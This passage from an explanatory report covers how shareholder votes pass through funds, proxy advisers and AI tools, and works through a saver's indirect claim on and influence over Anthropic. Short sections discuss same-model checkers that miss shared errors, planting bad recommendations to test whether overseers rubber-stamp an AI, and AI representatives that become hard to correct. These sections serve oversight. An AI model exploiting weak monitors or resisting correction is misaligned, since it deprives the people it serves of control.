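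A test of the model used close votes from 2020 to 2024, whose results were hard for the market to predict. Returns were about 1 percentage point higher when the result matched the model's recommendation, which happened in 53% of cases. In a separate comparison, profit margins and sales also grew faster in the year after votes that matched the recommendation. This is fairly good evidence that the model finds something shareholders miss, at least in close votes, which are a small minority.

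A fund that let this model vote might earn its savers more money, but their other wishes would have no effect because the model has no input for them. The model was more likely than ISS and Glass Lewis to oppose environmental and social proposals. It could not have taken into account that many members of the Dutch pension fund voted for more pressure on companies even though they expected it to cost them money. Bakker and colleagues offer the model's recommendations as a benchmark for what other aims cost, not as a guide to how shareholders should vote.

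### An AI representative for every saver

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose the opposite aim. Each saver in a fund would have a language model that learns their views and votes as they would. Savers would answer questions when they join, some of them open-ended, and could update their answers at any time. For each proposal, the fund would calculate:

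estimated support = Σ (saver's share of the fund × probability that the saver would vote yes)

The fund could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Savers would hear how their representative had voted and why, and could correct it.

Fulay and colleagues have not tested this on shareholders. They rely on earlier studies, which found that language models could predict people's votes on new policy statements from their previous votes, and that long interviews made predictions of survey answers more accurate. Other studies they cite found that models predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities, though more personal information reduces the difference.

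Design details could matter as much as accuracy. Suppose the model gives every saver a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. The fund would cast 60% of its votes in favour if it used these probabilities directly, but 100% if it first rounded each one to a yes or no. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open.

The case that AI would restore savers' influence starts from how little they have now. Almazora reports that 85% of investors in the Ipsos survey for Vanguard said managers should consider their preferences, but few take part in the existing choice programmes, and those who do must accept a ready-made policy. An AI representative could let the nurse vote for cheaper syringes and against the chief executive's pay. It would not have to be very accurate to represent savers better than a manager who ignores them. If it predicts votes correctly 75% of the time for both supporters and opponents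 of a proposal, a 10-point rise in savers' support raises the fund's support by 5 points.

That calculation assumes that the representative responds when savers change their minds, and accuracy doesn't guarantee this. A model that predicts the nurse's votes from age, job and income could be right most of the time and still vote the same way after the nurse's views had changed, because it forecasts how people like the nurse vote. Savers who trust their representative might also stop following the issues, and so have fewer changed views to report. Fulay and colleagues discuss this danger, citing the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and co-authors, but reply that most small investors hardly take part now and so have little involvement to lose, and that explanations of surprising votes might draw some of them in. The reply is reasonable for fund savers, but weaker for people who already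 vote their own shares.

Fulay and colleagues also hope later models could predict how savers would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. This would make the representative very hard to correct. If the nurse objects to a vote, the fund can answer that a better-informed nurse would have agreed, and nobody can check that claim.

The "investor assemblies" that Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore have proposed could partly test such predictions. About 150 randomly chosen savers would hear from experts and debate what the fund should do. If the models' predictions, made beforehand, matched the savers' conclusions, that would be real evidence of the models' accuracy. If they didn't match, the fund would have no basis for overruling what savers say they want.

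It also matters who runs the representatives. Fulay and colleagues call them "incorruptible", which is hard to accept because the fund manager would probably choose the model and write its instructions, and companies would try to influence what it reads. Consultants at Kekst CNC found that press releases made up nearly a third of the sources chatbots cited, while leading business media made up only 6%. They suggested testing whether companies should issue more press releases.

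### One model in many places

Managers who relied on ISS and Glass Lewis often made the same choices. Daly complained that a few firms' recommendations "can effectively become industry-wide fiats". AI could reduce this problem if each manager developed its own tool, but many tools may depend on the same few models. Estin and colleagues expect many of the small and midsize institutions that want help from AI to use ordinary chatbots, and they expect even large managers' own tools to rely on the major models.

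Shared mistakes do more harm than separate ones. Suppose nine funds with equal stakes decide a vote, and each follows an AI adviser that misjudges 10% of proposals. If the mistakes are independent, a majority votes wrongly on fewer than one proposal in 1,000. If all nine use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, they all vote wrongly on one proposal in ten.

Real cases are somewhere in between, since a chatbot can give two investors different answers to the same question. Taking the majority of many answers would reduce this random variation, but not a bias that affects every answer. Changing the model may not help much either. When chatbots supported a company's board, they cited support from proxy advisers as a reason 71% of the time, so a fund that replaces the proxy adviser ISS with a chatbot may still be following ISS.

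Using the same model at several layers of a chain can help or hurt. More instructions get through intact when the layers all make mistakes on the same ones, but shared mistakes are dangerous when one layer is supposed to check another. If a model gets 10% of votes wrong and an independent checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, only 1% of votes end up wrong. If the checker uses the same model and judges every vote the same way, it catches nothing, and the error rate stays at 10%.

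### Testing a layer

The same practical test works for a voting program, an AI adviser or a committee of people:

1. Change the human instruction and see whether the outcome changes.
2. Count how often people override the layer, and how often they should have.
3. Find out who could notice an error, and whether they could reverse it in time.

For software that gives the same answer every time, the first step is to enter opposite instructions for two small test accounts and check the final votes. A language model needs repeated runs because its answer may change by chance. If it votes yes in 80% of runs when the instruction is yes, and in 30% when the instruction is no, the instruction has 50 percentage points of influence. The test also works on a series of AI agents that pass an instruction along. Testing the entire series at once is best, because multiplying the agents' separate rates gives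 the wrong answer if their mistakes overlap.

Even if 60 tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. The result applies only to the system as it was that day. T. Rowe's systems would have passed in July, when staff changed the instruction and both systems kept the new instruction, but would have failed in September, when the new ballot arrived. The test needs repeating whenever something resets the layer, such as a replacement ballot, a software update or a new supplier.

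Overrides are harder to interpret. If portfolio managers reject 2% of a tool's voting recommendations, they may agree with the other 98% or may not have read them. One can find out by planting recommendations that clearly contradict the firm's policy. The same test works for an overseer who approves whatever an AI system proposes. Suppose managers catch 12 of 20 planted recommendations, missing 40%. If the tool's real error rate is 5%, and its real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, about 2% of all votes will still be wrong after the managers' review. The managers must be able to withdraw the planted recommendations before the votes go out.

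For the third step, it helps to write down who will check, which record they will use, and by when. In the Dell case, T. Rowe's voting team could have found and corrected the mistake in ISS's system at any time from 4 September until the vote on the 12th, but nobody was assigned to look. The person who checks should use a record from the far end of the chain. A confirmation from Broadridge would have shown how the shares would be counted, whereas T. Rowe's own screen still showed the July instruction as well.

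## A full worked example: from a pension saver to an AI company

Suppose the nurse has $100,000 in a workplace pension plan, all of it in the Vanguard 500 Index Fund, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. How much of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, does the nurse own, and how much say does the nurse have over it?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. S&P requires 12 months of trading before it considers a new company, so the fund can't buy Anthropic shares until late 2027 at the earliest (FitzGerald, *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). S&P also requires the company to be profitable (Vanguard, *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight*, 2026). For now, the nurse's money reaches Anthropic through companies whose shares the fund already owns. Of these, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have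 the largest stakes in Anthropic.

### Step 1: draw the three maps

| Layer | Money | Votes | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace plan | The nurse | None, unless the plan picks a voting policy | The employer chooses which funds to offer |
| Index fund | Its savers | Vanguard | Vanguard's stewardship staff |
| Alphabet | All shareholders | Two founders have 52.7% | A board that the founders can elect |
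| Amazon | All shareholders | One vote per share | A board with no majority owner above it |
| Anthropic | Holders of Class A and Class N shares | The founders' company has 50.1% of most votes | A board of seven, with four seats filled by a trust |

Alphabet has 5.82 billion Class A shares with one vote each, 836 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and 5.46 billion Class C shares with no votes (Alphabet, 2026). Class B therefore makes up 6.9% of the shares but 58.9% of the votes. Larry Page has 27.4% of all votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%.

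The effect was visible at Alphabet's meeting in June, where a proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that about 96% of the votes outside Class B supported the proposal, assuming that every Class B holder voted with the board against it. If 5% of the Class B votes were never cast, outside support would still be about 87%.

Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a simpler structure, with a single class of shares that carry one vote each. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, holds about 8% of the shares, according to the data provider Simply Wall St.

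Anthropic has five classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
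| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few limited matters |

The trust is supposed to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Existing trustees choose new ones, so the decisions map ends with a few people whom no shareholder can replace.

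### Step 2: multiply the claims on profits

According to the final prospectus, Amazon has 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google has 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The fund had net assets of $1,675 billion at the end of June, so the nurse owns about one part in 16.75 million of it.

The calculation below assumes that the fund holds 2.5% of Amazon and 2.5% of each of Alphabet's two traded classes, with a range of 2% to 3%. Index funds publish their holdings, so anyone who needs a precise answer can look these stakes up. A fund can't hold more than its manager does, and Boardroom Alpha, a data service, lists 5.9% of Amazon for the larger of Vanguard's two arms. The fund can't own Alphabet's Class B shares, so its share of Alphabet's profits is 2.5% of 93.1%, or 2.33%.

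| Share of $1 billion of Anthropic profit | Through Alphabet | Through Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| The company's claim | $134 million | $146 million |
| The fund's claim | $3.12 million | $3.65 million |
| The nurse's claim | 18.6 cents | 21.8 cents |

The nurse can claim about 40 cents of every $1 billion in profit, or 32 to 48 cents if the fund's stakes are between 2% and 3%. At the offer price of $83 a share, the nurse's indirect holding was worth about $445, less than half a percent of the pension. Anthropic lost about $81 billion in the first half of 2026, so there is no profit to claim yet.

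The size of the fund hardly affects the nurse's indirect share of each company. If the fund had twice the assets, it would own about twice as much of each company, but the nurse would own half as much of the fund.

Three details could change the result:

- Amazon also has notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. If they all did, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic and Google's stake would fall to about 12%. The nurse's claim would rise to about 52 cents.
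- The prospectus percentages leave out 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks selling the shares, had an option to buy. They bought all of them, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. This lowers every stake by about 1%.
- Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Micron also bought Class N shares at the offering, and the fund owns all five companies. Buyers other than Google spent about $16 billion, which would add at most $24 to the nurse's $445. Any earlier stakes would add more.

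### Step 3: follow the votes

If the fund gave its savers their exact portion of its votes, the nurse would direct about 16 of Amazon's 10.7 billion votes and about 9 of Alphabet's 14.2 billion.

At Alphabet, the fund has 2.33% of the profits but only 1.03% of the votes. It has no voting power when Page and Brin agree, because together they hold 52.7% of the votes. If they voted independently, the fund's Shapley-Shubik index would be about 1.1%. At Amazon, where nobody comes close to a majority, the fund's index is about the same as its 2.5% stake.

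Both routes stop at Anthropic because Amazon and Google hold only Class N shares, which give them no vote on general matters. Together they can claim 28% of the profits, but neither can vote for directors.

Even Class A shares would bring little power. Anthropic warns that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote", because the founders' 50.1% is a majority. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A majority wins. The founders also lose their 50.1% once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days.

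The founders win every general vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats, so they do not control everything. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. If the trust's four directors act together, the trust and the founders can therefore each block a merger, and each has half the power under the Shapley-Shubik index. On a question that the board settles alone, those four directors, acting together, have all the power.

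Class N shares do carry a vote where the law requires one, mainly on changes to the rights of the class. Amazon has 1.94 billion of these shares and Google has 1.77 billion. Together they would have a majority of the class unless the other holders had more than 3.7 billion. The nurse's chain does reach Anthropic in such a vote, but the vote would presumably concern the terms of the shares, not how Anthropic builds AI.

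### Step 4: apply the fund's pass-through rate

So far we have assumed that the fund votes exactly as its savers wish. Zytnick's estimates of the pass-through rate range from 0.6% to 47%. We round these to 1% and 50% as reasonable low and high cases.

The rate for the nurse alone could exceed 50% on some questions if the plan lets each member choose a voting policy. Otherwise it is close to zero.

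### Step 5: apply a range for automated voting

If software turns the fund's voting policy into ballots, a fair range for the pass-through rate in ordinary use is 50% to 100%. A failure like the one in the Dell vote would reduce it to zero for that ballot.

Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.5%, and multiplying the two high ones gives 50%. If the nurse's wishes changed, between 0.08 and 8 of the nurse's 16 Amazon votes would change with them. This assumes the two layers fail independently.

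### All index savers together

One saver's influence over any large company is tiny, so the total for everyone with money in index funds is more informative. Simply Wall St lists BlackRock's stake in Amazon as 6.9%. Boardroom Alpha lists 7.0% for Vanguard's two arms, 3.7% for State Street and 1.9% for Geode, which runs Fidelity's index funds. These stakes add up to 19.5%. Some of these shares are held outside index funds, and other managers also run index funds, so 20% is a sensible working estimate, with a range of 15% to 25%. The calculation uses the same figure for Alphabet's traded share classes.

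The next table shows the results for Anthropic. Every method based on votes gives zero, so the table also shows the results if Class N shares could vote like Class A shares. Amazon would then have 7.3% of the general vote and Google 6.7%, and the founders' company would still have 50.1%. The last column applies the combined range from steps 4 and 5.

| Method | The nurse | All index savers, if funds pass everything on | All index savers, low to high |
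|---|---|---|---|
| Profits, product rule | 0.4 billionths | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Votes today, all three rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If Class N voted: product rule | 0.15 billionths | 2.0% | 0.01% to 1.0% |
| If Class N voted: weakest-link rule | 60 billionths | 7.3% | 1% to 7.3% |
| If Class N voted: voting power | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profit and product rows show the sum of both routes. The weakest-link row shows only the stronger route, through Amazon, because adding weakest links can credit a holder with too much.

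The voting-power row is the right one for a general vote. If Amazon and Google had votes, the product and weakest-link figures would become positive, but no result would change, because the founders' company would still win whenever the founders agreed. With index funds holding 15% to 25% of Amazon and of Alphabet's traded shares, savers have a claim on 4.1% to 6.8% of Anthropic's profits.

### Check that nothing counts twice

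The profit claims have to add up to 100% once Amazon and Alphabet themselves are left out.

| Who can claim Anthropic's profits | Share |
|---|---|
| Index savers, through Alphabet | 2.5% |
| Index savers, through Amazon | 2.9% |
| Alphabet's other owners | 10.9% |
| Amazon's other owners | 11.7% |
| Everyone who holds Anthropic in another way | 72.0% |
| Total | 100% |

The nurse's 0.4 billionths is already part of the first two rows, as are the claims of everyone else in the same fund.

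The last row also includes some index savers. Vanguard expected its total-market funds to buy Anthropic after the fifth day of trading, and MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the company will join that index on 21 December. The public offering came to about 8.4% of Anthropic's shares. If index funds end up with a fifth of those, they will directly hold another 1.7% of the company for their savers, raising the index savers' total from 5.4% to about 7.1%. The extra 1.7% must be subtracted from the last row, because adding it as a new row would bring the table's total to 101.7%.

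These direct holdings are Class A shares, so their votes would count if the founders could not agree. A saver with money in both an S&P 500 fund and a total-market fund therefore has a small chance of influence through the total-market fund that the S&P 500 fund doesn't offer.

The last row also includes Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which has no owner. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into it. The money from those shares will go to whatever the fund supports, so a careful map would list the shares separately, as it would a foundation's.

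### Which assumption matters most

The uncertainty in the nurse's claim on profits is modest. The claim would rise by about 28% if all of Amazon's notes converted, and it could be 20% higher or lower within the range for the fund's stakes. Those stakes could be confirmed in a few minutes by checking the fund's list of holdings.

Influence is much less certain, because Amazon and Google have other ways to affect Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns that these companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that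 having those rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

The calculation therefore needs one more number, which can be called sway. It is the chance that a winning vote at Amazon would change something at Anthropic. Amazon's board would have to act on the vote, and Anthropic would have to go along with Amazon. Nobody has published an estimate of sway.

The table below starts from a middle case for all index savers acting through Amazon. Index funds hold 20% of Amazon and vote together, which gives them a Shapley-Shubik index of about 25%. The pass-through rate is 10%, the automated layer's rate is 75%, and sway is 10%. Multiplying the index by these three figures gives 0.19%. Each row changes only one assumption.

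| Assumption | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds' stake in Amazon | 15% to 25% | 0.13% to 0.25% |
| Automated layer | 50% to 100% | 0.13% to 0.25% |
| Funds' pass-through rate | 1% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.94% |
| Amazon's sway over Anthropic | 0% to 50% | 0% to 0.94% |

Sway is the most important assumption because it is the only one that can reduce the answer to zero. The 10% and 50% are guesses, so the table shows which number to investigate but is not a forecast. The route through Alphabet would add nothing as long as Page and Brin vote together, no matter how much sway Google has.

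The best evidence about sway would come from cases in which Amazon and Anthropic wanted different things, such as when Anthropic changed a plan after Amazon objected, or went ahead anyway. The contracts would also help, particularly any terms that let a supplier withhold computing power or financing, or that require its consent to a decision. If Anthropic became less dependent on Amazon, for example by moving much of its computing to another supplier, and its decisions then served Amazon's interests less, Amazon had probably been influencing them.

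Pass-through is the next thing to investigate, and the evidence is easier to get. For the nurse, it is in the plan's rules. For savers as a whole, it could come from surveying them before a contested vote at Amazon.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Several mistakes would have been easy to make in this example, and each produces signs that readers can look for in other estimates.

- **One figure for "ownership".** Index savers can claim about 5.4% of Anthropic's profits through Amazon and Alphabet and have no say in its general votes, so a single figure would hide one or the other.
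- **Stakes and valuations that count different shares.** Amazon's stake was worth $161 billion at the offer price, and press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Dividing one by the other gives 10.7%, although Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares. At $83 a share, the higher valuation implies about 18 billion shares, compared with about 13 billion outstanding, so it presumably includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue.
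- **A missing giant.** Alphabet's table of large shareholders lists BlackRock but not Vanguard. Vanguard reorganized in January and its parts now report separately, so it appears only in a footnote, which estimates its former holding at 8.5% of Class A. BlackRock's own figure comes from a filing made in February 2024.
- **A manager split across several lines.** Boardroom Alpha's ten largest holders of Amazon include two entries for BlackRock, with 2.3% and 1.9%. Adding them gives 4.2%, well short of the 6.9% that Simply Wall St reports for the whole firm.
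- **A positive number below a majority owner.** The 2.0% that the product rule would give index savers if Class N shares could vote is an example.
- **A search that ends at the largest vote.** Someone who stopped at the founders' 50.1% would miss the trust, which has no general vote and no claim on profits but fills most of the board.
- **More digits than the inputs allow.** The nurse's claim works out at 40.4 cents per $1 billion, but the fund's stakes are known here only to within a fifth. "Between 30 and 50 cents" is as much as the calculation supports.
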